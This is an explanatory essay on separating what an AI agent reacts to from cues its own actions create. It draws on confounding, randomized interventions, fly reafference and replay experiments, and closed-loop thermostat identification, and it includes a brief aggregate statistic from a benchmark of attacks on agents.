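# When an agent's own actions produce the cue it seems to react to

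## Why watching an agent act does not show what it reacts to

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It might be a program that plays a video game, steers a car, or works through a software task by typing commands. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody wrote the rule down. Instead, training adjusted the network's numerical weights until the behavior scored well. Researchers who want to know the rule therefore often place the agent in an environment, let it act, and record what happens. Each recorded run is called a rollout. A rollout is on-policy if the policy under study produced it without outside interference.

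Suppose a coding agent changes its plan whenever an error message appears in its rollouts. The error message is the event, the occurrence that the policy seems to react to. The cue is the observation that drives the action, and it may not be the event. With an agent, we have particular reason to doubt that the two are the same, because an agent's actions help determine what it observes next. The coding agent may have caused the error message with a careless edit that also changed a file or added a line to a log. An observation like this, which the agent's earlier action produced and which occurs together with the event, is a by-product. A policy that responds only to the by-product can look the same in every rollout as one that responds to the event.

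In statistics, confounding is a misleading association between two things that arises because a third thing influences both. When the third thing is the agent's own earlier action, it is called agent-caused confounding.

Notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl helps to state the problem exactly. In it, do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that X equals x. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate the difference with visits to the doctor. Ill people see doctors, so P(illness | visit), the probability of illness among people who happen to visit one, is high. Making a randomly chosen person visit a doctor causes no illness, so P(illness | do(visit)) is just the ordinary rate of illness. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe the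 operation as a substitution in a set of equations, each of which gives one variable's value in terms of its causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone, so whatever used to cause X no longer affects it.

The claim that a policy reacts to an alarm is a claim about P(retreat | do(alarm)). On-policy rollouts supply P(retreat | alarm).

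### Two ways for a trace to take the event's place

An agent's own history can mislead an observer in two ways, and they call for different experiments.

Sometimes a single earlier action causes both the event an agent seems to react to and other changes that could be the cue instead. Suppose pressing a lever sets off an alarm and leaves a robot standing at the left wall. If the robot then retreats, either the alarm or the wall could be the cue.

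In other cases the agent does not cause the event, but its response leaves a trace that it can later react to instead of the event. For example, an alarm sounds and a robot walks to the left wall. The alarm stops, and twenty steps later the robot leaves by the left-hand door. The policy may have kept the alarm in memory, or it may take whichever door is nearest.

Sounding the alarm at random separates the explanations in the lever case because it breaks the link between the alarm and the wall. It doesn't help when a trace stands in for an outside event. A randomly timed alarm still sends the robot to the left wall, and the robot still leaves by the left-hand door, whether it remembers the alarm or reads its position. The alarm causes the exit either way, so the experimenter has to move the robot after the alarm has stopped to tell which explanation is true. Some maze agents do read their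 position instead of remembering a signal.

### A lever and an alarm

In the lever case, suppose the agent presses the lever in half its episodes, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Pressing sounds the alarm 90% of the time and always leaves the agent at the left wall. In episodes without a press, the agent ends up elsewhere and no alarm sounds. So out of 100 typical episodes, 45 have a press and an alarm, 5 have a press but no alarm, and 50 have neither.

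An agent could follow one of three policies. Under policy R, it retreats if the alarm sounds. Under policy L, it retreats if it is at the left wall, whether or not the alarm sounds. Under policy X, it retreats only if the alarm sounds and it is at the left wall.

An analyst with the rollouts compares the retreat rate in episodes with an alarm and episodes without. All three policies retreat in all 45 alarm episodes. In the 55 quiet episodes, R and X never retreat, while L retreats in the 5 where the lever failed to set off the alarm, a rate of 5/55, or 0.09. The on-policy difference is therefore 1 for R, 0.91 for L and 1 for X. L ignores the alarm but scores almost as high as a policy that reacts only to the alarm. The small gap between 0.91 and 1 does little to distinguish them, since real policies are noisy. A policy that retreats at every alarm, and also at random in one quiet episode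 out of eleven, scores 0.91 too.

Suppose instead that a coin flip sets the alarm on or off after the agent has had its chance to press the lever. The agent is now at the left wall in half of the alarm episodes and half of the quiet ones. Policy R retreats in every alarm episode and in no quiet one, a difference of 1. Policy L retreats in half of the episodes in each group, a difference of 0. Policy X retreats in half of the alarm episodes and in none of the quiet ones, a difference of 0.5.

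The coin flip sometimes makes the alarm sound when the agent did not cause it (injection) and sometimes prevents an alarm that the lever would have set off (suppression). Both are needed to tell all three policies apart. Injection is often easier to arrange, but if an experimenter only added alarms to episodes in which the agent did not press, policy X would look indifferent to the alarm. X never retreats when it is away from the wall, so its difference is 0, the same as L's. Suppression alone would not distinguish X from R, because at the wall both retreat with the alarm and stay put without it.

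| Difference in retreat rate, alarm minus no alarm | Policy R | Policy L | Policy X |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy rollouts | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Alarms injected at random, unpressed episodes only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarms suppressed at random, only where the lever would have set one off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip sets the alarm in every episode | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Missing records and missing comparisons

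Two separate failures cause the bad on-policy numbers, and they are easy to confuse. Hernán and Robins (2020) treat them as violations of two different conditions in *Causal Inference*, a textbook mainly for health and social scientists.

One problem is that a relevant variable may not be recorded. Hernán and Robins imagine doctors who prefer to give heart transplants to nonsmokers. If nobody records smoking, the transplant patients will do better partly because they smoke less, and no recalculation can remove that advantage. In the lever example, the missing variable is the agent's position. An analyst whose log lists only alarms and retreats can only calculate the difference of 0.91. If the log also includes position, the analyst can compare episodes at the same wall. In the 50 left-wall episodes, L retreats in all 45 with an alarm and all 5 without one, so the difference drops to 0.

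Memory is an easy variable to leave out when analyzing trained agents. Déletang and colleagues write the agent's side of the interaction as two steps, in which the new memory state depends on the old one and the latest observation, and the action depends on the memory state. The past therefore affects the present action only through memory, which a video of the behavior does not show. With software agents, an analyst can at least log the full memory, along with every observation, action and random seed. Nobody can do that with patients, and Hernán and Robins stress that no test on the data can establish that the list of recorded variables is complete.

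Even a perfect log may not show which cue an agent reacts to. A fourth policy, which retreats if its memory records a press of the lever, would act the same as L in every episode. Logging the memory would not distinguish the two policies, because the memory of a press and the position at the wall always occur together.

That is the other failure, a lack of overlap. Overlap means that the event sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't in otherwise similar situations. Epidemiologists call it positivity, and Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption*, state it as a requirement that treatment levels vary within groups that share the same confounding factors. In symbols, if E is the event and C the recorded circumstances, P(E = e | C = c) must be greater than 0 for both values of e and for every c that arises. If doctors give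 a transplant to every patient in critical condition, even the most thorough files contain no untreated critical patient for comparison.

The lever example has overlap at the wall, because some presses leave the alarm silent. It has none away from the wall, because the alarm never sounds there. Full records are therefore enough to tell L apart from R and X, but not to tell R from X, which differ only in what they do when an alarm sounds away from the wall.

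If the alarm follows every press, only two kinds of episode remain. In one, the agent presses, is at the left wall, hears the alarm and retreats. In the other, it does not press, is elsewhere, hears no alarm and does not retreat. Policies R, L and X all produce both kinds in equal proportion, so any set of rollouts has exactly the same probability under each policy. No reanalysis can therefore separate R from L, and a million episodes would help no more than ten. A regression may still return a number, but that number comes from the assumed shape of the regression. An analyst can often detect a lack of overlap by counting the empty cells in a table, whereas an unrecorded variable leaves no such sign.

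Déletang and colleagues simulated a case in which two explanations fit the same recordings equally well. Two agents, one blue and one red, stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads, choosing a direction at random. The other tries to match it but steps at random 10% of the time. The researchers started with a probability of 0.5 that blue leads. Watching the agents step freely did not change this probability, whether or not their steps matched. Then the researchers forced red to step left. If blue stepped right, the probability that blue leads rose to 0.82, and if blue also stepped left, it fell to 0.36.

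The same problem affects a common way of studying language-model agents, in which a person or another language model reads transcripts of finished rollouts and names the cause of each failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that we cannot tell from such labels whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They had two language-model coders search 41 papers on agent failure for any that restored an agent partway through a task and let it continue. One coder found one such paper and the other found three.

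In an observational analysis of ActBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a service's response rather than a local file. That percentage alone does not show that agents are more vulnerable to attacks in service responses, because service responses carried the attack in 84.6% of the labeled tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show a difference in either direction. The benchmark's designers created this confounding, but an analyst reading transcripts has no better defense when the agent's own actions create it.

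Language models have also done poorly at reading a record of an agent's actions and picking out the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% on the 2025 benchmark Who&When.

### What makes an intervention exogenous

The simplest exogenous intervention is a change the experimenter makes on a schedule that does not depend on the agent's choices. For example, the experimenter might flip a coin in each episode to decide whether to make the change. Engineers also intervene this way when they inject a test signal into a running feedback controller and analyze only the part of the response that follows the injected signal.

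Taken strictly, that definition would rule out some useful designs. An experimenter may want to inject alarms mostly in situations that the agent seldom reaches, and that schedule depends on what the agent has done. Medical statisticians have long had a way to handle this kind of dependence. In 1986, James Robins set out a general theory for comparing treatments that change over time, and Hernán and Robins explain it with an imaginary trial of HIV therapy that randomly assigns treatment each month. The probability of treatment is 0.4 for untreated patients with a high count of CD4 immune cells, 0.8 for untreated patients with a low count and 0.5 for patients already on treatment. Sicker patients get more treatment, but this is still a genuine experiment, called a sequentially randomized experiment, because within each group only chance determines who is treated.

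The probability of intervening may depend on the recorded history but, given that history, must not depend on anything else that bears on the agent's next action. An operator who triggers the alarm on a hunch that the robot is about to misbehave breaks this rule, and so does a trigger that reads an unlogged part of the agent's memory. The experimenter must also know the probability, and it must lie strictly between 0 and 1 in every situation of interest, which guarantees overlap by design, meaning that intervening and not intervening are both possible in each of those situations.

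Knowing the probability matters because the raw comparison can mislead when the alarm's probability depends on the press. Suppose the experimenter switches the alarm on with probability 0.8 after a press and 0.2 otherwise. Out of 100 episodes, 40 have a press and an alarm, 10 a press and silence, 10 an alarm without a press, and 40 neither. Policy L retreats in 40 of the 50 alarm episodes and 10 of the 50 quiet ones, a raw difference of 0.6, even though it ignores the alarm. Dividing each episode's weight by the probability of the alarm setting it received corrects this. The groups of 40 then count as 40/0.8 = 50 and the groups of 10 as 10/0.2 = 50, and L's difference returns to 0. The same weighting reduces policy X's raw difference from 0.8 to 0.5, which matches its result when a coin flip set the alarm.

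The change also has to be well defined. Hernán and Robins point out that "a weight gain of 20 kilograms" is not a well-defined treatment, because a man who gains it by eating more may fare differently from one who gains it by exercising less. Similarly, an "alarm" can be a siren alone or a siren together with a flashing light and a locked door. If the lever sets off all three and the experimenter injects only the siren, a policy that reacts to the light will appear not to react to alarms.

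The clearest account of which situations a measured effect averages over comes from mobile health, where researchers test phone prompts in micro-randomized trials, which randomize each participant repeatedly, sometimes thousands of times. In one such trial, BariFit, people who had undergone weight-loss surgery had a 0.5 probability each morning for 112 days of receiving a text reminder to log their food. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2019) defines what such a trial measures as a causal excursion effect. This effect compares two short departures from the trial's protocol, treating at a given moment and not treating at that moment, with no further treatment in either case until the researchers have measured the outcome. Before the departure, the trial follows its protocol, and the effect averages over all the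 histories that result, except for any features the analyst chooses to hold fixed.

An average of this kind can hide how much the effect varies between situations. In a simulation by Qian and colleagues, the true effect on a logarithmic scale was 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 depending on the participant's circumstances, and the average was 0.477. Policy X is a more extreme case, because its 0.5 averages an effect of 1 at the left wall and 0 everywhere else, weighted equally. If the agent pressed the lever in 90% of its episodes, the same policy would score 0.9. The average depends on both the policy and the situations its actions lead to, so it makes sense to report the effect separately for each situation wherever the data allow.

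The history also includes past interventions. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) notes that the excursion effect therefore depends on the trial's randomization probabilities. An agent with memory may respond differently to an alarm after forty false ones than it would to its first, so a test that injects alarms constantly may not measure the agent's usual behavior.

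### The argument that on-policy data are free of confounding

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and reward, would object that all this is unnecessary. Schulte and Poupart argue that when an agent learns online, from its own experience, ordinary conditional probabilities are already causal. Confounding between an action and its reward requires a hidden factor that influences both. But an agent's actions depend only on what it has observed and what it has inferred from those observations, and the learner has access to all of that, so the actions have no hidden cause.

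Their formal statement is short. Let A be the action, Y any outcome, and X a set of observations that includes all the direct causes of A. Then

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a).

An example from soccer or hockey illustrates the result. The player and the goalkeeper are each either healthy or injured, and the player is either close to goal or not, all with even odds. The player shoots only when healthy and close to goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is injured. A coach who cannot observe the player's health sees shots from close range succeed half the time. If the coach ordered a shot from close range regardless of the player's health, it would succeed only a quarter of the time, because half of those shots would come from an injured player. The player knows about the injury, and so finds the same success rate by watching as by intervening.

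Schulte and Poupart are right about the question they ask, which is what effect an action has. For the learner, this is P(reward | do(retreat)). The analyst wants P(retreat | do(alarm)), which treats the alarm as the cause. An earlier action, the lever press, both set off the alarm and put the agent at the wall, and recording every cause of the retreat does not change that.

The equation also holds for any X that contains the direct causes of the action, even if X includes irrelevant observations. A learner that conditions on both the alarm and its position will therefore estimate rewards correctly without having to find out whether its policy is R, L or X. The analyst can apply the same equation to the alarm by conditioning on its direct cause, the press. This returns us to the earlier comparison among left-wall episodes, which is correct but can be made only where there is overlap.

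Schulte and Poupart note that the equality can fail when a learner studies someone else's behavior through different observations, as when a drone films traffic without capturing the tail lights that drivers respond to. The equality also does not cover questions asked in hindsight ("the shot missed; what if the player had passed?"), even in online learning. They also discuss a complication that arises when time steps are so coarse that an action and its immediate effect, such as braking and the brake light, fall into the same step.

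### Editing the network's inputs instead

A more practical objection is that the policy is a program, so the analyst can delete the alarm from a recorded input, run the network again and see whether the output changes.

Editing the agent's input is sometimes enough to show what it reacts to. If the policy has no memory, its action depends only on the current input. If the analyst can also find and alter everything in the input that carries the event, and the environment could produce the altered input, then the edit is a proper intervention on what the agent observes. Deleting the alarm from a left-wall input distinguishes L from the other two policies, and adding an alarm to an input from elsewhere in the room distinguishes R from X. This works even though the alarm followed every press in the recordings, because the analyst is no longer limited to the recorded inputs.

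An agent that heard the alarm three steps ago may retreat now because it remembers the alarm. Deleting the alarm from the current input would then change nothing, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the alarm is irrelevant. The same problem arises in language-model agents, because the model typically rereads a transcript of its own past at each step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a case study of web-browsing agents, reports that corrupting the list of available actions left the agent's choice unchanged when the chosen page element also appeared in its history.

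An analyst can edit the agent's history as well as replace the latest tool result. Shah treats these as two distinct do-operations, and after either one the agent decides afresh at every later step. But the more an analyst rewrites, the greater the risk of creating an input that could never occur. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the case of an agent whose error also changed the world. If the analyst erases the error from the transcript but leaves the damage in place, the agent faces a combination that its normal operation would not produce. The network will still return an action, but that action may have little to do with the rule the agent follows in ordinary use.

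In the lever example, a silent alarm at the left wall would be new to a network that had trained with a perfectly reliable lever. The room can still produce this situation, because the siren could break. Cutting the siren's wire creates it and keeps everything else in the room consistent, while an analyst who edits recorded inputs has to find every trace of the alarm by hand.

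## Self-caused and external motion in the fly experiments

An animal that moves changes what it sees, so biologists who study reflexes have long had to separate reactions to outside events from reactions to events the animal caused. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt made this distinction with flies in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950).

The experiment relied on the optomotor reflex. When a striped drum rotates around a fly, the fly turns with the stripes. Outside the laboratory, this reflex keeps a fly on course. If a gust of wind turns the fly to the left, the scene slides to the right across its eyes, and the fly follows it by turning right, which restores its heading.

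A fly that voluntarily turns left in a stationary drum also sees the stripes slide to the right. If image motion alone triggered the reflex, it would oppose every voluntary turn, yet the fly turns freely. Perhaps the fly's nervous system switches the reflex off during voluntary movement, or perhaps the reflex stays on but does not respond to the image motion expected from the fly's own turn.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees around the long axis of its body. This swaps the positions of the eyes, so horizontal motion appears reversed. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) recounts that in a moving drum, the fly then turns against the stripes. In a stationary drum, once it starts to turn in either direction, it keeps circling. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) explains that this circling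 rules out a reflex that is switched off during voluntary movement, because then the fly would turn normally even with its head rotated.

To see why the fly circles, suppose it turns left at 10 degrees per second (the numbers here are made up). Normally it sees the stripes move right at 10 degrees per second, as it expects, so there is nothing to correct. With its head rotated, it sees them move left at 10 while still expecting them to move right at 10. The difference is 20 degrees per second to the left, so the reflex makes the fly turn left faster, which increases the difference.

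| Explanation | Drum moves around the fly | Fly turns in a still drum | Fly with rotated head turns in a still drum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex responds to all image motion | Turns with the stripes | Reflex opposes the turn | Keeps circling |
| Reflex is off during voluntary turns | Turns with the stripes | Turns freely | Turns freely |
| Reflex responds only to unexpected image motion | Turns with the stripes | Turns freely | Keeps circling |
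| What the flies did | Turned with the stripes | Turned freely | Kept circling |

Rotating the drum does nothing to separate the three explanations, because all of them predict the same response.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called sensation caused by an animal's own action reafference, and sensation caused from outside exafference. If you shake a branch, receptors in your hand produce reafference. If you hold a branch that the wind is shaking, the same receptors produce exafference. The researchers proposed that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to the sensory system. The sensory system uses this copy to subtract the expected reafference, and whatever remains must have an outside cause.

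The circling is weaker evidence for the efference copy. The fly's expectation could instead come from sensors in its body that register the turn. In 1951 Mittelstaedt pointed out that the behavior required neither an efference copy nor such sensors, since any feedback loop can run away if its sign is reversed. More direct evidence came later from recordings of neurons. *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system* (Kim, Fenk and colleagues, 2016) describes a neuron associated with the reflex that receives silencing signals from the motor system when a tethered fruit fly makes a rapid turn in flight.

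An animal can also be wrong about which motion is self-caused and which is external. Wilkins and Stathis recall the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's observation that the world seems to move when you press gently on your eye, but not when your eye muscles move the eye, even though you cause the motion in both cases.

### Why a reaction to injected events may not carry over

Flies turn with moving stripes when an experimenter rotates the drum, but not when the stripes move across a fly's eyes because the fly is turning. An experimenter who only rotated the drum would miss this difference. Similarly, a policy's reaction to injected events does not establish that it reacts to events it causes itself.

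In the lever example, a policy might retreat from an alarm unless it has just pressed the lever. In on-policy rollouts, every alarm follows a press, so the policy never retreats and appears to ignore alarms. If the experimenter injects alarms into episodes without a press, it retreats every time. If a coin flip decides whether the alarm sounds in every episode, the average difference in retreat rate is 0.5, the same as for policy X, which retreats only from alarms at the left wall. But after a press, the alarm makes a difference of 0 for the new policy and 1 for policy X, and without a press these values are reversed.

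A policy can treat alarms it caused differently from other alarms only if it has some information about their cause. That information may be a memory of its last action or an observation of a by-product, such as the wall. Language-model agents usually have their earlier actions in their context as text, and some models respond differently to their own errors than to errors made by others.

### Replaying what the subject saw

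In a replay experiment, the experimenter records what a subject sees or hears while its movements control the scene, then plays the recording back. The subject receives the same sequence of images or sounds but no longer controls it. If its response to some event changes, that sequence cannot fully explain the response.

In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) did this with people. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and scalp electrodes that recorded electrical activity. They walked for five minutes around an oval virtual corridor, about 7 by 5 meters, that moved past them as they walked. Every 10 to 15 seconds the scene froze for half a second, 22 to 26 times in total. In the terms used for policies, each freeze suppressed an event that the participant's walking would have caused. The participants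 then sat and watched a recording of the same scene, including the freezes.

While participants were walking, a freeze produced a strong response over the visual part of the brain, peaking after about 180 milliseconds. The same freeze in the recording produced a much smaller response (p < 0.001). The recording always came second, so the participants might have grown used to the freezes. To check, the researchers had a separate group watch the previous participant's recording first and then walk, and the response was again larger during walking.

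However, sitting down changes more than control over the scene. A reviewer of a version of the study titled *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses in occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* objected that the researchers needed to control for participants' actions. Walking might make the brain respond more strongly to a freeze whether or not the walker controls the scene. The researchers' best reply is that the brain responded similarly in both conditions when the scene started moving again, so walking does not amplify every visual response. It could still amplify the response to freezes in particular. The researchers also removed the up-and-down and sideways tilting of the head from the recording to reduce nausea, so it was not an exact copy. Even so, about 23% of participants felt sick enough to stop. The few who watched a full recording also responded less to its freezes than to those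 during walking.

Experiments on mice show that the reviewer's worry is serious. In *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2021) showed moving stripes to mice that never controlled them, and stopped the stripes for one second in a random quarter of trials. Of 1,019 neurons, 615 responded reliably to the stop, and they responded more strongly when the mice were running. By the usual criterion, 13% of the neurons would have counted as detectors of a mismatch between movement and vision. Many of the neurons may simply respond best to still or slow images, and respond more to everything during running.

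In a follow-up, *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023), Muzzu and Saleem therefore recommend comparing animals that run and control the scene with animals that run during a replay. They discuss another group's reanalysis of data from mice raised in the dark. Mice that had only ever seen scenes they controlled responded more strongly to a halt in the scene when they were in control than when they ran during a replay. Mice that had only ever seen uncontrolled scenes responded about equally in those two conditions. But they still responded more strongly when running in control than when standing still during a replay, so the older comparison, which used those two conditions, would have wrongly suggested that they detected a mismatch.

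Solyga and Keller (2025), in *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex*, used sound to make a comparison closer to the recommended one. A tone grew louder as a mouse ran faster, and the researchers cut it off for one second at random times, about every 15 seconds on average. Then they replayed the same sound while the mice remained free to run. Across 4,755 neurons, the average response to the silence was significantly weaker during the replay. The mice ran about as much during the replay as before, so the amount of running is unlikely to explain the difference.

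Replay is less informative for a trained policy than for an animal. If a policy computes its actions only from its observations, replaying a complete run with the same random seed makes it repeat the same calculation and produce the same actions. Replay can change its behavior only if the policy also receives its own past actions as input and those actions now differ from the recorded ones. For example, the policy might not press the lever this time but still receive the recorded alarm.

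Even then, replay preserves the links among the recorded observations, although it breaks the link between those observations and the agent's present actions. The alarm still arrives together with the view from the left wall, so a policy that reacts to the wall will look the same as one that reacts to the alarm.

### Estimating what an action changes

Wilkins and Stathis ask how an artificial agent could learn to separate reafference from exafference when it only ever experiences a mixture of both. Their answer is to compare each action with doing nothing. Let x be the current observation, X′ the next one, a an action and ∅ the null action, meaning the choice to do nothing. The self-caused effect of a is

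E[X′ | X = x, do(A = a)] − E[X′ | X = x, do(A = ∅)],

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. The external effect is the change that would happen anyway, E[X′ | X = x, do(A = ∅)] − x. Added together, the two give the total expected change.

Wilkins and Stathis estimate this effect separately for each observation because it can vary. For example, a step into a neighboring space changes the agent's position by 1 if the space is empty and by 0 if it is occupied.

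The algorithm trains a neural network f to predict how the observation will change, given the current observation x and an action a. At each step the agent acts, and the algorithm records the actual change. It then runs the network twice, once with the null action ∅ and once with the action the agent took. The estimated external effect is f(x, ∅), and the estimated self-caused effect is f(x, a) − f(x, ∅). The algorithm adds these two estimates and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error between the sum and the actual change.

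The f(x, ∅) terms cancel in that sum, leaving f(x, a). The model is therefore trained only to predict the next observation, and the subtraction alone separates self-caused from external motion. The method needs data in which the agent sometimes does nothing in the same situations where it acts at other times. Where the agent always acts, f(x, ∅) is an extrapolation, and it can be wrong even if the model predicts the effects of other actions well.

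Another assumption, parallel trends, is that the external effect is the same whichever action the agent takes. Suppose a ball would roll 10 centimeters if the agent did nothing, but the agent catches it. The formula gives an external effect of +10 and a self-caused effect of −10. The comparison with doing nothing is correct, but the 10 centimeters of external motion never took place.

The method also assumes no hidden confounders, so the agent must choose its action from the current observation alone. An agent with memory can violate this assumption. If it remembers that a door is about to open and tends to step back just beforehand, stepping back will be correlated with the door opening, and the method will wrongly count the opening as an effect of the step. Wilkins and Stathis acknowledge that beliefs formed from earlier observations can cause such confounding. Choosing actions at random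 removes the confounding.

Wilkins and Stathis tested the method on Cartpole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole by pushing left, pushing right or applying no force. The network recovered the effect of each push on the velocities of the cart and pole, and classed the pull of gravity as external. They contrast the network with an earlier walking robot whose model of its own movements, learned on flat ground, included the effect of Earth's gravity. They say such a robot would fail to stabilize itself on Mars.

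In Cartpole, the external effect also includes motion left over from the agent's earlier pushes. The method isolates what the latest action adds, so it would classify an alarm the agent set off three steps ago as external. Wilkins and Stathis suggest following an action with a series of null actions to measure delayed effects, but leave this to future work.

Another test, Artificial Ape, resembles the fly's situation more closely. An agent in a three-dimensional scene can rotate its view left or right or keep it still, while the platform under it rotates at random. When the agent and the platform turn in opposite directions, the two motions cancel and the image barely changes. The network still recovered both motions, helped by the platform's color, which indicated the direction of the platform's next turn. The method also separated the player's chicken from the passing cars in the video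 game Freeway. The paper presents these results as graphs and images without error scores, so it is hard to tell how precise the separation was.

All three environments have an obvious way to do nothing, but many others don't. A drone pilot could define doing nothing as switching the motors off or as keeping them at their present power. Compared with switching the motors off, hovering for one second raises the drone by about 4.9 meters, the distance it would otherwise have fallen. Compared with keeping the power constant, hovering has no effect. Wilkins and Stathis respond to a related objection, that doing nothing also affects what the agent observes, by defining that effect as the environment's. Their definition separates the agent's effects from the environment's once someone has chosen a null action, but it doesn't help to choose one.

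A chess player has to move, and a customer-service agent that doesn't reply may lose the customer. An experimenter can still compare any two actions in such cases, but the result depends on which two are chosen and no longer divides the next observation into self-caused and external parts.

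## Measuring a feedback controller's response while it is running

A thermostat turns up the heat when a room is cold, and the heat then warms the room. A recording of temperature and heating power mixes the two effects. Engineers call the task of separating them closed-loop identification, because the loop from observation to action and back stays closed while they measure.

Let y be the room's temperature in degrees above the target, and u the heating power above its usual level. The controller, which is the policy here, follows

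u = −Ky + w,

and the room responds according to

y = Gu + v.

K is how strongly the controller reacts to each degree, and G is how many degrees each unit of heat adds. w is noise in the controller's actions, and v is an outside disturbance such as the weather. Both average zero and are independent of each other. Each pair of values describes a period long enough for the heater and the room to settle. The analyst wants to find −K, the controller's response to temperature.

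Solving the two equations together gives

y = (Gw + v)/(1 + GK) and u = (w − Kv)/(1 + GK).

A regression of u on y estimates their covariance divided by the variance of y. The factor 1 + GK cancels, which leaves

slope = (G var(w) − K var(v)) / (G² var(w) + var(v)).

Suppose G = 2, K = 0.5 and both variances are 1. The slope is then (2 − 0.5)/(4 + 1) = +0.3, while the true response is −0.5. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the thermostat adds more heat when the room is warmer.

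The slope is a weighted average of −K, the right answer, and 1/G, which depends on the room but not on the controller. It equals −K if only the outside disturbance varies, and 1/G if only the action noise varies. In the example, 1/G = 0.5 gets 80% of the weight and −K = −0.5 gets 20%.

More data will not help, because a room with G = 3 and a controller with K = 4.5 would produce exactly the same variances and covariance of u and y if w had variance 29 and v had variance 1.8125. If the noise is normally distributed, the recordings contain no other information, so a response of −4.5 fits them as well as −0.5 does.

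Engineers usually know the controller, because they built it, and want to learn about the system it controls, which they call the plant. The same error can then occur in reverse. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives an example in which a standard analysis of the plant returns the inverse of the feedback instead.

### Powers's behavioral illusion

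Psychologists can make a related mistake, which Powers (1978) called the behavioral illusion in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. Suppose a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns to follow a bug. A plot of the head's angle against the bug's position gives a nearly perfect line, because any bird that keeps the bug in the center of its view has to turn by that angle. The line reflects the geometry of the situation, but an experimenter might mistake it for a property of the bird's nervous system.

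In the thermostat's equations, each degree of disturbance v changes the action by −K/(1 + GK). With G = 2, this response is −0.4950 for a controller with K = 50 and −0.4995 for one with K = 500. Both values are close to −1/G, so a tenfold difference in K barely changes the response.

Powers showed the effect in people who used a handle to hold a cursor steady on a screen. A computer pushed the cursor up and down with a random disturbance that people could not see directly. In one experiment, the computer also made the cursor three times as sensitive to the handle at the edges of the screen as at the center. Most people did not notice the change. A plot of handle position against the disturbance then followed the inverse of the curve Powers had programmed into the computer.

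The correlations were just as misleading, because an analyst who ranked them to find the cue would discard the right one. Handle position typically had a correlation above 0.99 in absolute value with the invisible disturbance and below 0.1 with the cursor, even though the disturbance could reach the person only through the cursor. The thermostat model can produce a similar pattern. With G = 1, K = 30, var(w) = 30 and var(v) = 1, the action has a correlation of −0.98 with the disturbance and exactly 0 with the observation.

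Powers's illusion differs from the slope of 1/G in the noisy thermostat, where the analyst mistakes the action's effect on the observation for the observation's effect on the action. In Powers's experiments, an outside disturbance does cause the action, but measuring that effect reveals little about the controller. An analyst who wants to measure the controller's response therefore needs more than an outside cause.

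Powers also covered parts of the screen to find out what a person was controlling. The screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and the handle moved all of them. The person chose one to hold steady. When Powers covered that cursor with a strip of cardboard, it began to wander, while covering the others had no effect.

Researchers disagree about whether the behavioral illusion explains the power law of movement. When people move along a curve, their angular speed varies roughly with the 2/3 power of the curvature, and many researchers think this reveals how the body produces movement. Marken and Shaffer (2017), in *The power law of movement*, argued that the law is a behavioral illusion. Zago, Matic and colleagues (2018), in *The speed-curvature power law of movements*, replied with mathematical and physical examples of motion that violates the law. If motion can violate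 it, we still need to explain why people mostly follow it, and Zago and colleagues discuss biological constraints that might be the reason. Marken and Shaffer defended their view in a later letter. The dispute does not affect the algebra above.

### Using only the injected part

Suppose an experimenter warms or cools the room by a random amount d, which has variance 1 and is independent of everything else in the system. The room's equation becomes y = Gu + v + d. Because d adds to the outside disturbance, the total outside variance rises from 1 to 2. The regression of u on y now gives (2 − 1)/(4 + 2) = +0.17, which still has the wrong sign.

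The regression fails because it uses all the variation in temperature, including the part that the heater caused. The remedy is to use only the part that moves with d:

cov(u, d) = −K var(d)/(1 + GK) = −0.25

cov(y, d) = var(d)/(1 + GK) = 0.5

Dividing the first by the second gives −0.5, which is exactly −K. The unknown factor 1 + GK cancels, and neither noise variance appears. Statisticians call d an instrumental variable.

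| Calculation for the thermostat | Result |
|---|---|
| Slope of u on y, no injection | +0.30 |
| Slope of u on y, with injection | +0.17 |
| Slope of u on d | −0.25 |
| Slope of u on d, divided by slope of y on d | −0.50 |
| True response, −K | −0.50 |

The heater offsets half of each injected degree before the period ends, so the controller reacts to only half a degree for every degree injected, and the slope of u on d alone is −0.25. Dividing that slope by the slope of y on d corrects for the offset.

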